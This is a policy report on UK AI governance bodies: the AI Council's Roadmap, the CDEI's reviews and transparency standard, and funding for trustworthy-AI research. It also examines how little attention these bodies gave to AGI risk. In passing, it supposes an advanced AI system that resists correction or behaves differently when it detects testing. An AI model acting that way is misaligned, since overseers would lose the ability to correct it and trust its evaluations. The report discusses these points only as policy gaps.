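In 2020 the Lords asked what the government had done to make developers aware of AI's risks. Solloway cited the ethics guide, advice on explaining automated decisions, and training. She did not mention AGI in her letter, and neither she, Dinenage nor Gratton raised it at the October hearing.

The Office came closest to a forward-looking role when it supported a group of ministers on future regulation. The group was supposed to do horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of change, to identify where new technologies would require new rules. It met in October 2018 and February 2019 and recommended a white paper, which appeared in June 2019. The resulting measures included a council to continue the scanning and an online tool to help small firms see which regulations applied to them.

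The passage about AGI in the 2021 strategy shows that somebody who wrote or approved it knew the subject, but it doesn't show that following the AGI debate was part of any official's job. By February 2024 the government had a central team of ten officials for AI risks, according to the minister Saqib Bhatti (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence*.

According to its *About us* page, the Office for Artificial Intelligence became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was created in 2023 and later stopped using the Office's separate name.

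## What did the AI Council advise, and did the government listen?

The AI Council, a committee of about 20 people from companies, universities and public bodies, advised the government from 2019. In January 2021 it asked ministers to write a national AI strategy, and they published one within nine months. They took up most of the subjects the Council had raised, but often promised less than it wanted.

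### Who sat on the Council

The idea of a council came from the Hall–Pesenti review, according to a slide presentation by the AI Council (2021). Hall later joined the Council. Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of CognitionX, an online platform that gave companies access to AI experts, chaired it. She also ran CogX, a large AI conference, and served as the government's AI Business Champion, encouraging firms to use AI, according to the UK Government announcement.

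The secretaries of state at BEIS and DCMS confirmed the appointments of Goldstaub and the other members, according to the UK Government's *AI Council*. They seem to have published no criteria for choosing between candidates. Digital Watch's *UK appoints AI Council* reported that the first Council had 21 members, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. DataIQ's *Top academics and business people join AI Council* also listed Alice Webb, the BBC's director for children's programmes and education. By January 2021 both had left and the Council had 20 members.

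| Main affiliation | Members in January 2021 |
|---|---|
| Companies | Tabitha Goldstaub (CognitionX), Alice Bentinck (Entrepreneur First), Chris Bishop (Microsoft Research), Ann Cairns (Mastercard), Paul Clarke (Ocado until 2020), Priya Lakhani (CENTURY Tech), Marc Warner (Faculty) |
| Universities and research institutes | Pete Burnap (Cardiff), Claire Craig (Oxford), Wendy Hall (Southampton), Nick Jennings (Imperial College London), David Lane (Edinburgh Centre for Robotics), Neil Lawrence (Cambridge), Máire O'Neill (Queen's Belfast), Adrian Smith (Alan Turing Institute) |
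| Public bodies | Rachel Dunscombe (NHS Digital Academy), Patricia Hodgson (CDEI), Mark Walport (UKRI until 2020) |
| Other organisations | Kriti Sharma (AI for Good), Martin Tisné (Luminate) |

The Council met quarterly. It had no statutory duties or powers, so it could not spend public money or make rules, and ministers could ignore its advice.

The AI Council's official aims were in tension. Members were supposed to watch for new AI technologies and their effects, but also to promote the use of AI. One of their three main areas of work was "tackling negative perceptions" of AI, to make businesses and the public more confident about it. The Council could still have warned ministers privately about dangers from advanced AI, but a public warning would have been hard to reconcile with that work.

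### Members with something at stake

Several members had a professional or commercial interest in the policies they discussed. DeepMind had someone on the Council in 2019 and again by September 2021, this time its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was separately advising the Office for AI. Lawrence held a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind, and Bishop ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge.

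Warner was chief executive of Faculty, a company that builds AI systems for clients including the government and the NHS. In Faculty's *The UK has the chance to be a world leader* (2021), published the day after a Council meeting on the national strategy, he suggested that departments might have to consider small and medium-sized British suppliers first. He also suggested a Treasury fund for buying AI from UK technology companies. Such a fund could have brought Faculty business, but he made the proposals under the company's name, so readers could take that interest into account.

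The interest was not always commercial. Smith ran the Alan Turing Institute when the Council recommended that it receive "assured long term public sector funding". But the Council criticised the institute's membership model for shutting out excellent research teams elsewhere in the country.

Members officially represented themselves, not their employers. Their employers were publicly known, but the government does not seem to have published a register of members' interests, so it is unclear what they declared or whether any of them withdrew from discussions about their own organisations.

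### The AI Roadmap

The AI Council started work on a shared vision for AI in June 2020 and published it as the *AI Roadmap* in January 2021. The *AI Roadmap* says it reflects the views of Council members and more than 100 other experts. The Council had found some of the people who helped through an open call in October 2019, which drew over 450 replies.

The AI Council mainly asked for a national AI strategy that would increase investment "for a decade and beyond". Germany had committed €3.1 billion to its own strategy up to 2025, and France had pledged €1.5 billion up to 2022. The Council thought that Britain could not lead in every part of the economy and needed a strategy to set priorities and a timetable. It described its document as a set of recommendations and offered to run workshops to help officials write the strategy itself.

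The 16 recommendations fell into four groups. The first, on research, included more public investment, a Turing Institute with a stronger presence outside London, and "moonshots", which are ambitious, high-risk programmes with a defined goal.

On skills, the Council wanted a ten-year programme of fellowships, doctorates, master's degrees and apprenticeships. It believed demand could justify five to ten times as many places as the Hall–Pesenti review had proposed. It also wanted better tracking of diversity in the AI workforce, and an online academy to help teachers and the public understand AI. It wanted every child to leave school with a basic sense of how AI works.

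The recommendations on data and public trust were probably the boldest. The Council recommended making more data available and suggested a Public Interest Data Bill. Under the bill, a local authority that used software to select benefit claims for investigation might have to reveal the software's purpose and training data. Residents would have a right to meaningful input, and regulators could impose sanctions. The Council argued that existing law mostly protected people as individuals, while technology companies made money from data about whole groups.

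The Council's remaining recommendations covered the use of AI by businesses and public bodies. It proposed helping start-ups and improving government purchasing, and identified healthcare, climate change and defence as areas where AI could be especially useful.

### What the Council said about safety

The Roadmap does not contain the phrase "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI", and does not discuss existential or catastrophic risk. The word "aligned" appears, but in reference to foreign states whose interests may conflict with Britain's. "Long-term" describes things like funding, ambitions and public acceptance.

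The Council often wrote about safety, usually in connection with data sharing, national security or the use of AI products. One of its proposed moonshots would have developed methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI" to get more industries to use AI. Such research might also have helped with more powerful systems, although the Council did not say so.

In the same chapter, members described the public's hope for a technology that "behaves as people and businesses hope and expect". This is close to a definition of alignment, but the Council presented it as a matter of responsible practice and public involvement, and did not ask whether a very capable system might resist correction. The Council also recommended testing smart machines in "living laboratories", controlled versions of real surroundings, before releasing them more widely. Such a trial can reveal that a delivery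 robot drives into people, but it would be less reliable for a system that could tell it was being tested.

The Council did urge the government to plan "for the next 10-50 years", a period in which some researchers expected AGI. It also thanked Hassabis and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had warned publicly about losing control of advanced AI. So the Council had access to people who took the subject seriously, and either they did not raise it or the Council decided to leave it out.

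### Asking the AI community

In June 2021 the Council and the Turing Institute surveyed people who researched, developed, worked with or used AI. Ministers had already committed to a strategy, according to *Contribute to 'AI Council's National AI Strategy Ecosystem Survey'*, a notice from the Cambridge data science centre C2D3. Lancaster University's *Interested in shaping the UK’s National AI Strategy?* gave the survey's closing date as 20 June. The organisers received over 400 responses and published a summary in early September, about two weeks before the strategy appeared.

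| Statement about the UK or the respondent's own field | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The UK should seek to lead the development of data governance for AI | 88% |
| There are significant barriers to recruiting and retaining top AI talent | 81% |
| There are areas with low adoption of AI but high potential benefits | 80% |
| More regulation of AI is a priority for public trust | Over three-quarters |
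| Public investment in talent could relieve bottlenecks in AI research | About three-quarters |
| Adoption across the economy depends on government initiatives and investment | 70% |
| Changes in the law would encourage adoption | About half |
| The UK invests enough in applying AI across its research sector | About a third |
| The current workforce has sufficient training in AI skills | 18% |

The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not represent everyone working in AI. Many stood to gain from public spending on their field, so their wish for more of it is unsurprising. Their support for regulation is more surprising, because it could have meant extra work for some of them.

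Not everyone agreed about regulation. ICAEW's *AI Strategy Survey* (2021), a response from the chartered accountants' professional body, argued that there was no evidence that professional services needed specific new rules on AI, and that existing regulators should deal with any new risks.

The OECD's *AI Ecosystem Survey* (2025) notes that the questions followed the Roadmap's four themes. Long-term risk was not one of them, and it does not feature in the main reported results or in the four questions that ICAEW quoted. However, one of those questions asked what else respondents wanted to tell the team writing the strategy, so someone worried about AGI could have said so there. ICAEW used its answer to offer help with a programme on AI in professional services.

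### From Roadmap to strategy

The government credited the Council with a "central role" in gathering evidence for the strategy. The table compares the Council's main recommendations with the summary of key actions at the front of the strategy.

| What the Council recommended | What the government promised in its key actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI strategy | A strategy with a ten-year vision | Adopted |
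| A sustained increase in public investment | A new programme to align existing research funding schemes, with no sum attached | Weakened |
| Long-term funding and regional centres for the Turing Institute | Work with the institute on updating ethics and safety guidance | Funding and centres absent |
| A large, ten-year expansion of AI training | Continued support for existing courses, plus short "bootcamps" and new visa routes | Weakened |
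| AI literacy for everyone and an online academy | Help to make AI programmes for schools accessible | Weakened; academy absent |
| Better access to data | A framework on the government's role, and a review of which public datasets to release | Adopted as further work |
| Public scrutiny of automated decisions, possibly through a new law | An analysis of algorithmic transparency, leading to a possible standard for government | Weakened; new law absent |
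| A leading role in international governance | A pilot hub for technical standards and investment in the Global Partnership on AI | Adopted |
| More support for AI start-ups | An evaluation of the private funding that growing AI firms need | Weakened |
| Greater use of AI in health and defence | Strategies for both | Adopted |

An item missing from these key actions could still appear elsewhere in the strategy, but ministers had not made it a priority. The table shows that they were more willing to address the subjects the Council raised than to adopt its more expensive or demanding proposals. For example, the Council had called the existing training programmes "a good start, but only that", but ministers mostly promised to continue them.

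Timing may explain some of this. The government was due to set departmental budgets in a Spending Review that October, a month after the strategy came out, and officials could hardly promise large sums that the Treasury had not yet agreed. The AI Council's *Minutes of the Previous Meeting* (2021) record that members discussed on 9 September how the strategy and the review would interact.

The Council was not solely responsible for the strategy either. Peers had also called for one, and in February 2021 ministers told them that the Roadmap echoed the peers' message. But peers had wanted a five-year plan, and ministers chose a ten-year one, which was closer to the Council's proposal. Some other matches between the Roadmap and the strategy are weaker evidence of the Council's influence, because the health service was already working on AI and the Council had welcomed an earlier commitment to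 a defence AI agency.

The Council's influence is even harder to find on long-term risk. In the key actions, the government also promised horizon scanning for AI safety and work to "mitigate catastrophic risks", neither of which had a counterpart in the Roadmap. The minutes of the September meeting do not mention AGI, though members discussed the strategy's "overall narrative and themes", which could have included it. The text was probably close to final by then, because officials described its three pillars in the same words as the published version. A member could have suggested the AGI passage earlier or privately, but it did not come from the Council's published advice.

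### Was it too close to industry?

Company executives and founders held seven of the Council's 20 seats in January 2021, and academics and research leaders held eight, so the numbers alone don't show that industry dominated. The absence of anyone from a trade union or consumer group is a better reason for concern. The Council itself acknowledged that automation put jobs at risk, and it cited evidence that automated public services especially threatened the rights of the poorest people.

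The Council's advice went beyond what companies wanted. Its proposed data bill would have exposed them to more scrutiny and possible sanctions, and the Council also raised concerns about a few large firms controlling the data that smaller rivals needed. Ministers included several measures to help business in their key actions but left out the bill, so if the strategy favoured industry, the Council was not the only reason.

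The government promised in the strategy to "renew and strengthen" the Council's role. Instead, the Council held its final meeting on 21 June 2023, and the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replaced it with a wider group of expert advisers, as DIGIT reported.

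## What did the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation achieve?

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was the third of the new AI bodies and the one that ministers promised to make independent by law, though they never did. In its first two years, the CDEI investigated online targeting and biased algorithms, and the government took up some of its advice, usually late and in a weaker form. From 2021, its main job was to help public bodies and companies put government policy into practice.

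### A promise of independence

In 2017 a joint working group of the Royal Society and the British Academy called for better stewardship of data. That recommendation "in part led to" the new centre, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement on Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2017). The Conservatives had also made a manifesto commitment on data ethics, and the chancellor funded the centre in that autumn's Budget.

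Matt Hancock set out the plans in June 2018 in DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). Britain already had data protection law and regulators for sectors such as finance, but DCMS wanted the CDEI to look for gaps between them. A program that rejects job applicants without explanation, for instance, might concern both the data protection regulator and the equality regulator. The CDEI would also promote good practice and advise ministers, but it would not regulate anyone. DCMS suggested six themes: targeting, fairness, transparency, liability, access to data, and intellectual property.

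More than 100 organisations and individuals replied, and most supported the idea. Some businesses thought the plans focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities and academics worried that a body with close links to industry would struggle to challenge unethical practice. That November, ministers responded in DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) that ethics and innovation supported each other, and they made only limited changes to the plans.

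Respondents also strongly supported a statutory footing, under which an Act of Parliament would establish the CDEI and define its job. Ministers would then need Parliament's agreement to change it. DCMS had called a statutory footing "critical" to the CDEI's independence and authority, and thought the CDEI might also need a legal power to request information. In the meantime, the CDEI would be an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair had to agree each year's work with the secretary of state.

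The first chair was Roger Taylor, founder of the healthcare data firm Dr Foster. According to Research Professional News, he told MPs in February 2019 that there was "not a lot of legislative time available" and that he hoped to settle the CDEI's status early in 2020. No decision followed until 10 September 2021, when the minister John Whittingdale announced in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021) that the existing status was "adequate".

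| What DCMS promised in November 2018 | The position in September 2021 |
|---|---|
| A statutory footing after an initial phase | Not planned "at this time" |
| A reply to substantive recommendations within six months | Almost 17 months for online targeting and seven for bias |
| An annual report from the CDEI, which the secretary of state would lay before Parliament | No requirement to report to Parliament separately from DCMS |

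A crowded parliamentary timetable is a believable reason for the delay in 2019. But in 2021 Whittingdale said instead that the CDEI was getting new objectives and did not need a statutory footing to meet them.

### Online targeting

Online targeting means using data about people to decide which adverts, posts or videos to show them. The government asked the CDEI to investigate it in the October 2018 Budget, and the CDEI published *Online targeting* on 4 February 2020. According to Computer Weekly, the evidence included academic research, public discussions around the UK and a study of eight regulators. Only 29 per cent of people trusted platforms to target them responsibly. Taylor wrote that most people wanted more control over targeting but did not want it stopped.

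The CDEI recommended "systemic regulation" of the software that chooses what people see. Suppose a video site keeps recommending dieting videos to a teenager who has watched one. A systemic regulator would ask how the company had designed its recommendations and whether it had checked their effects on children. A regulator that judged the videos one at a time might find nothing wrong, because each may be legal and fairly harmless.

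Ministers adopted much of this approach in the draft Online Safety Bill of May 2021. According to the UK government's *Appendix B* (2021), companies would have to assess and reduce risks from their recommendation systems, and the communications regulator Ofcom could fine them up to 10 per cent of their turnover. But the bill would not guarantee a code of practice on targeting. It also would not cover harm from advertising, so it would have done nothing about the job adverts the CDEI had found, which reached more men than women because women were more expensive to advertise to. Ministers were reviewing the rules on online advertising separately.

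The CDEI's influence is hard to measure because DCMS was already working on online safety when the review began. CDEI staff shared their evidence with the officials responsible, and Oliver Dowden (2021) wrote in *Letter to CDEI Chair Roger Taylor* that it had helped "significantly" to inform the policy. He was thanking Taylor for his service, so his praise was probably somewhat generous.

### Bias in algorithms

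The same Budget led to the CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, which the pandemic delayed until November 2020. The CDEI studied recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. It took evidence from the public and interviewed companies that built or used algorithms. It also commissioned the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, to research policing, and Faculty, whose chief executive sat on the AI Council, to research technical ways to reduce bias.

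An algorithm can pick up bias from past decisions. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that a British medical school's computer program had discriminated against women and people with non-European names when choosing applicants to interview. Leaving sex out of the data may not solve the problem, because other details, such as a career break, can stand in for it. The omission can also make bias harder to detect, since an employer that doesn't know which applicants are women can't check how the program treats them. Many organisations wrongly believed that data protection law stopped them from collecting such information.

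The CDEI found the evidence unclear on whether algorithms were worse than people, and thought that careful use of data could make some decisions fairer. Its 17 recommendations mostly called for clearer guidance on existing law, more work by existing regulators and greater openness in the public sector. It did not ask for a new regulator or an Act of Parliament on bias.

Algorithms had become front-page news by the time the review came out. In August 2020, Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had used one to help award grades after the pandemic stopped pupils sitting their exams, and the results caused an outcry. Taylor chaired both Ofqual and the CDEI, which gave him a serious conflict of interest in the CDEI's first big test of public relevance. He stepped back from changes to the final version of the review, and the CDEI disclosed this in a footnote. The CDEI had no direct role in assessing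 what Ofqual had done.

### What happened to Recommendation 16

The CDEI's sixteenth recommendation was a "mandatory transparency obligation" on all public sector organisations. It would apply when an algorithm had a significant influence on a significant decision about a person, such as whether they received a benefit. The organisation would have to publish why it chose to use the algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the wider decision and what it had done to ensure fair treatment.

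Nobody knew how widely public bodies used algorithms. The CDEI cited a newspaper investigation that found 140 of 408 councils using privately developed risk-assessment tools, and academic research that found 53 of 96 using algorithms for prediction and similar purposes. People could already request much of this information under freedom of information and data protection law, but they had to know what to ask for. MPs and the Law Society had also called for public registers.

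In July 2021 Dowden neither accepted nor rejected a mandatory duty. He wrote that the CDEI was helping the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a new unit in the Cabinet Office, develop and pilot transparency measures. To find out what people would want to know, the CDEI commissioned public discussions from the research company BritainThinks, which reported on them in *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*.

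The government published the resulting Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. It gave public bodies a template for describing a tool's purpose, how it worked and how it affected decisions, and a public website for the completed records. Completing a record was still voluntary at the end of 2022, two years after the CDEI had called for an obligation.

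In February 2024, ministers announced that central government would have to use the standard. Officials introduced the requirement in phases from March 2024, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Each department had to list its algorithmic tools and identify those that significantly influenced decisions affecting the public or dealt directly with the public. It then had to publish a record for each of these, unless an exemption applied. By the end of 2025, departments had done this for all the relevant tools they had identified by that March. The website held 125 records when the OECD page was written.

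The requirement kept the phrase "significant influence" from the CDEI's recommendation but was narrower. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance only "encouraged" public bodies outside central government to take part. The police did not have to take part either, and DSIT's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a reply to a freedom of information request, lists just two policing records. The requirement did not cover policing or local government, the two parts of the public sector that the CDEI had examined in detail.

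It was also based on government policy rather than legislation. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI* warned that departments would have to interpret the scope and exemptions themselves, which could lead to "failures to disclose". Still, a person affected by a central government algorithm could now find out about it without first guessing that it existed.

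### Ranking risks and checking systems

In June 2020 the CDEI published its first AI Barometer, which used the judgement of more than 100 experts to rank the opportunities and risks of AI in five sectors, including health, finance and criminal justice. The rankings could help ministers set priorities by showing what worried specialists, but they did not measure how often harm occurred. Dowden praised the Barometer as a contribution to public debate but did not link any particular policy to it.

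The CDEI also worked on AI assurance, which means measuring, testing and auditing AI systems so that others can judge whether to trust them. For example, a company that buys software to sort job applications usually can't see how it was built. An independent auditor could check whether the software rejected women more often than equally qualified men, and the company could use the results to decide whether to keep it.

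The CDEI had suggested in its bias review that this market might need licensed auditors or professional qualifications. In *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), it promised a roadmap for making Britain a world leader in the new industry, and it published one that December. The roadmap did not require anyone to have a system audited, so demand would have to come from customers, regulators or companies that wanted to protect their reputations.

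### Where long-term risk stood

The CDEI's remit allowed it to consider the distant future. In 2018 DCMS wanted it to anticipate "longer term issues emerging on the horizon", especially any that needed immediate action. Its terms of reference included horizon scanning for new AI technologies, which ministers kept even though some respondents feared that worrying about future harms would lead to rules that held back innovation.

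Neither consultation document mentions AGI or catastrophic risk. The closest of the six themes was transparency, under which DCMS asked "when and to what extent we should retain human control over decision-making". Officials were thinking of decisions that people could not explain, not of a system that might resist correction. DeepMind and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence were among the respondents, but DCMS's summary of responses does not mention AGI.

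The CDEI preferred to work on problems that already existed. Its *Interim report* on bias said that some challenges were "with us now and are not merely theoretical". This was reasonable for a small new body, since people were already losing jobs and loans because of badly designed software. The Barometer's division into sectors also suited harms that a doctor or a banker might recognise, but it left no obvious place for a system that was dangerous because it could operate in every field.

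By 2021 the CDEI's three priorities were data sharing, AI assurance and public sector projects. Its new advisory board included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, but ministers announced his appointment only 12 days before they published the National AI Strategy, so he had little time to influence it in that role.

### Watchdog or delivery unit?

The CDEI could investigate a subject and publish recommendations that ministers might find awkward, but it was never a full watchdog because it could not demand information or punish anyone. In 2021, Whittingdale gave it a different "primary role", "operationalising government's data and AI policy". A team that helps the Ministry of Defence write ethical principles for AI may tell officials privately that a project is a mistake, but it is less likely to say so in public.

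The CDEI defended the change by arguing that organisations now needed help putting principles into practice. Its bias review supports this, as it found that many organisations knew about the risks but not how to address them. By September 2021 the CDEI was working with Police Scotland on data-driven policing, with recruiters on hiring tools and with the Department for Education on guidance for children's social care. These projects showed demand for practical help, but they were still under way, so there was not yet evidence from them that the help worked.

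The transparency standard is better evidence for the defence. A recommendation alone would not have told a department what to publish, and the CDEI's work with the CDDO helped to produce something officials could use. But the standard also shows the value of the earlier role, since the CDEI had called for an obligation in an independent review before anyone asked it to help design a template. In *Edwina Dunn* (2023), her farewell post after chairing the advisory board, Dunn began her account of its achievements with the policy reviews.

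The CDEI could still have done practical work if it had been given a statutory footing. Legal independence would not have made ministers accept Recommendation 16 any sooner, but it would have made it harder for them to use a written statement to turn their adviser into a delivery team. That change probably made the CDEI more useful to the organisations it worked with but removed much of its freedom to give the government advice it had not asked for.

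By March 2024 the government had renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

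## How much public research money went to making AI trustworthy and reliable?

The AI assurance that the CDEI promoted depends on research, because auditors can only check what researchers know how to measure. The largest public programme clearly devoted to such research between 2018 and 2022 was UKRI's £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. The government put more money into doctoral centres, fellowships and the Alan Turing Institute, but did not say how much of it went to making AI trustworthy. In the 2021 strategy, it also promised a National AI Research and Innovation Programme whose theoretical work would support safety, but UKRI was still preparing for it a year later.

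### Four aims under one label

Funders used "trustworthy" for research with several aims. One was reliability, which for a driverless car means driving safely every time, including in fog or on a road it has never seen. A team at Bristol studied how to design machines whose functions change over time, a hard version of this problem.

The University of Leicester led a project on verification, which means showing that a system meets a stated requirement, such as never passing a red light. A test drive covers only the situations the testers thought of, so researchers also look for mathematical proofs that cover every situation of a certain kind.

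A car's AI would be unfair if its cameras missed pedestrians with dark skin more often than others, and after a crash the victim's family would want it to be transparent enough to show why it did not brake. Outside transport, the UK government reported in its 2022 AI Action Plan that the health department had committed £1.4 million to research on AI and racial and ethnic inequalities.

The government's published lists of AI investments contain no project aimed at the problem of aligning advanced AI systems. Driverless cars barely raise this problem, because they can only make plans about driving. In Britain, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute both had people working on alignment, largely with company or philanthropic money.

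### Driverless cars and robots

UKRI announced the hub of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme in June 2020. The University of Southampton led the hub, with Nottingham and King's College London as partners. An autonomous system takes in information about its surroundings, learns, adapts and makes decisions with little or no human control. The aim was to make such systems trustworthy "by default", according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020).

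The hub's share was £11.7 million, including £4 million for small exploratory projects, according to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*. Seven research teams, which UKRI called nodes, would get £3 million each. UKRI launched the first six later in 2020, according to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *ECR Staff to lead Research Nodes*. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists the node leaders, as does a version of the announcement from ARPAS-UK, the drone industry's trade association.

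| Node | Lead university | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | How should engineers design a system whose functions change over time? |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | What rules and checks should autonomous systems face? |
| Resilience | York | How can a system cope with events its designers did not expect? |
| Security | Lancaster | How can it withstand an attack? |
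| Trust | Heriot-Watt | What makes people trust a robot, and when are they right to? |
| Verifiability | Leicester | How can anyone check that it meets its requirements? |

The programme partly examined how people react to machines. Passengers' trust in a self-driving car, for example, may not match how well it drives. The Heriot-Watt node brought in cognitive scientists and psychologists as well as roboticists, with partners at Imperial College London and Manchester, according to National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems*.

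The choice of subject for Britain's largest dedicated programme on trustworthy AI probably owed more to researchers than to ministers, the Office for AI or the Sector Deal. The programme grew out of EPSRC's Big Ideas initiative, and King's College London described it as "community-led". UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund provided the money and EPSRC managed the programme, according to the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop trustworthy autonomous systems* (2020).

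York also had a large programme that does not belong in a total of public spending, because the government did not fund it. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme began in 2018 with about £12 million from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, and the university itself. Its researchers developed methods for writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company running robots in a warehouse, for example, would have to explain why the robots would not hit anyone and show the tests behind each claim.

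### Doctoral centres, fellowships and the Turing Institute

The government backed 16 AI doctoral centres with up to £100 million. The clearest example of safety research among them was the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, run by King's College London and Imperial College London. Its students worked mainly on AI that uses explicit models and rules. If a delivery robot plans its route from a written list of what it may and may not do, an engineer can check the plan against the list. That is much harder when the robot's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training.

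Divided equally, the £100 million would have given each centre about £6 million, though the actual grants may have differed. Students at other centres could also have studied reliability or fairness, so the King's and Imperial centre's share is a minimum estimate of the funding for safety-related doctoral work.

The £46 million for Turing AI Fellowships funded people at various stages of their careers. Wendy Hall told MPs and peers in March 2022 that there had been five fellowships in the first phase, 15 in the second and five in the third, according to the Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022). She said the aim was to recruit and retain researchers who might otherwise move to the US west coast. Safety research was not the scheme's purpose, though a fellow could work on it.

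The Turing Institute's spending on trustworthy and reliable AI is the hardest to separate from its other spending. In December 2018 it took the lead on two programmes worth £48 million, according to the University of Southampton's *£48 million funding boost to spearhead new research* (2018). The first would apply data science and AI to four areas of science, industry and government, and the second was a collaboration with the British Library. Both were mainly about using AI and data science.

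But the institute also did influential work on ethics and safety, including its 2019 guide for the public sector. Separately, it worked with 12 partners in low- and middle-income countries on data justice, which concerns who benefits from data and who suffers from its misuse. The UK government invested £1 million in this research through the Global Partnership on AI. The government's lists of AI investments don't include a separate figure for all the institute's work on ethics and safety.

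### Setting it against £2.3 billion

In its 2021 strategy, the UK government said it had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014. That total covered more than research. It included £250 million for the NHS AI Lab, £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles, and more than £372 million that the British Business Bank had invested in AI companies. All the items for which the strategy gives an amount add up to about £1.2 billion, roughly half the total.

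Some of the rest may have gone to projects that the UK government listed in 2021 as Sector Deal achievements. These included up to £100 million for five centres using AI in pathology and medical imaging, up to £79 million for AI in engineering, urban planning and healthcare, and £30 million for the Bayes Centre, a data science institute in Edinburgh. The strategy does not break down the £2.3 billion in enough detail to confirm this.

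The figure was also incomplete. The UK government said in a footnote that its list excluded defence and did not capture all AI spending across central government. The table compares the figure with the money that could reasonably count as trustworthy-AI funding.

| Investment | Sum | Part clearly about trustworthy AI | Included in the £2.3 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI investment counted in the strategy | More than £2.3 billion since 2014 | No figure given | – |
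| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | £33 million from 2020 | All of it | Unclear; not among the listed examples |
| 16 AI doctoral centres | Up to £100 million | One centre by name, with no separate sum | Yes |
| Turing AI Fellowships | £46 million | Unknown | Yes |
| Two programmes led by the Turing Institute | £48 million from 2018 | Unknown | Probably; the institute is listed without a sum |
| Data justice research with the Turing Institute | £1 million | All of it | Unclear |
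| Programme on AI ethics and regulation | £8.5 million | All of it | No; launched after the strategy |
| Research on AI and ethnic inequalities in health | £1.4 million | All of it | Probably not; announced after the strategy |
| York's Assuring Autonomy programme | About £12 million from 2018 | All of it | No; charitable and university money |

£33 million is about 1.4 per cent of £2.3 billion, but this is not the share of AI spending that went on safety, because the two figures cover different periods and the larger one includes investments in companies. That percentage also leaves out safety work inside bigger programmes. For example, the NHS AI Lab was meant to speed up the "safe adoption" of AI, and part of the money for self-driving vehicles presumably went on preventing crashes.

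Adding up the table would also count some money twice. Universities often publicised both a whole programme and their own part of it, so adding Southampton's £33 million, Nottingham's £12 million for the hub and Heriot-Watt's £3 million would count £15 million twice. UKRI's *£8.5 million programme to transform AI ethics and regulation* announced £8.5 million for AI ethics. This probably included the £3.5 million that the Arts and Humanities Research Council, part of UKRI, offered for a director to run a programme with the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to UKRI's *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*.

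Published funding figures differ for the second round of fellowships for world-leading researchers. The University of Southampton's *Second call for global AI leaders launched at AI UK* (2022) reports that the digital minister, Chris Philp, announced the round in March 2022 with £20 million available. The University of Oxford's *Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships* gives a figure of up to £8 million.

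A further £117 million for doctoral centres was meant for a new round of centres, so almost none of it could have paid for research by the end of 2022. UKRI would open the competition in November 2022, and the first students would start in the 2024–25 academic year. In July 2022 the UK government described the money as an investment "towards the 16 Centres for Doctoral Training", which reads as though the existing centres would get more money.

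Ministers continued to combine different kinds of spending in 2023, when they announced a package for both the AI workforce and trustworthy AI (UK Government, *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*). The University of Southampton went on to lead Responsible AI UK, a four-year programme worth £31 million. Its main projects were in health and social care, law enforcement and financial services, according to the university's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024).

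### Did any grant name AGI or alignment?

None of the research investments in the government's 2021 list or its 2022 Action Plan is explicitly about AGI or alignment. This is weak evidence about individual grants, because ministers listed programmes and totals rather than thesis titles. A student at one of the doctoral centres could have written about alignment without it appearing in either document.

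Answering the question would require searching the titles and summaries in UKRI's public grant records. Researchers might have used other terms, such as "safe reinforcement learning" (training a system through rewards without letting it do anything dangerous). If such grants existed, the government did not advertise them, even after it had said that it took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously.

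Research on narrower systems might still help with more advanced ones. Methods for finding out why a neural network made a mistake could be useful whether the network steers a car or does something far more general. Verification is less certain to carry over, because a proof needs a precise requirement. "Never pass a red light" is fairly easy to write down, but "act in the patient's interests" is not, and much of the difficulty of alignment comes from goals that are hard to specify. The £33 million programme therefore invested seriously in the safety of robots and vehicles, but only indirectly in the safety of AGI.

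### The programme that was meant to support safety

The National AI Research and Innovation Programme was the strategy's main new promise on research. The UK government said that UKRI would launch it to connect a research system that was "rich but siloed", meaning strong but divided between disciplines. The programme had five aims:

- develop new AI technologies, including responsible and trustworthy AI;
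- support creative and high-risk ideas;
- recruit and train researchers;
- connect researchers around the country, with the Turing Institute at the centre;
- help businesses and public bodies adopt AI.

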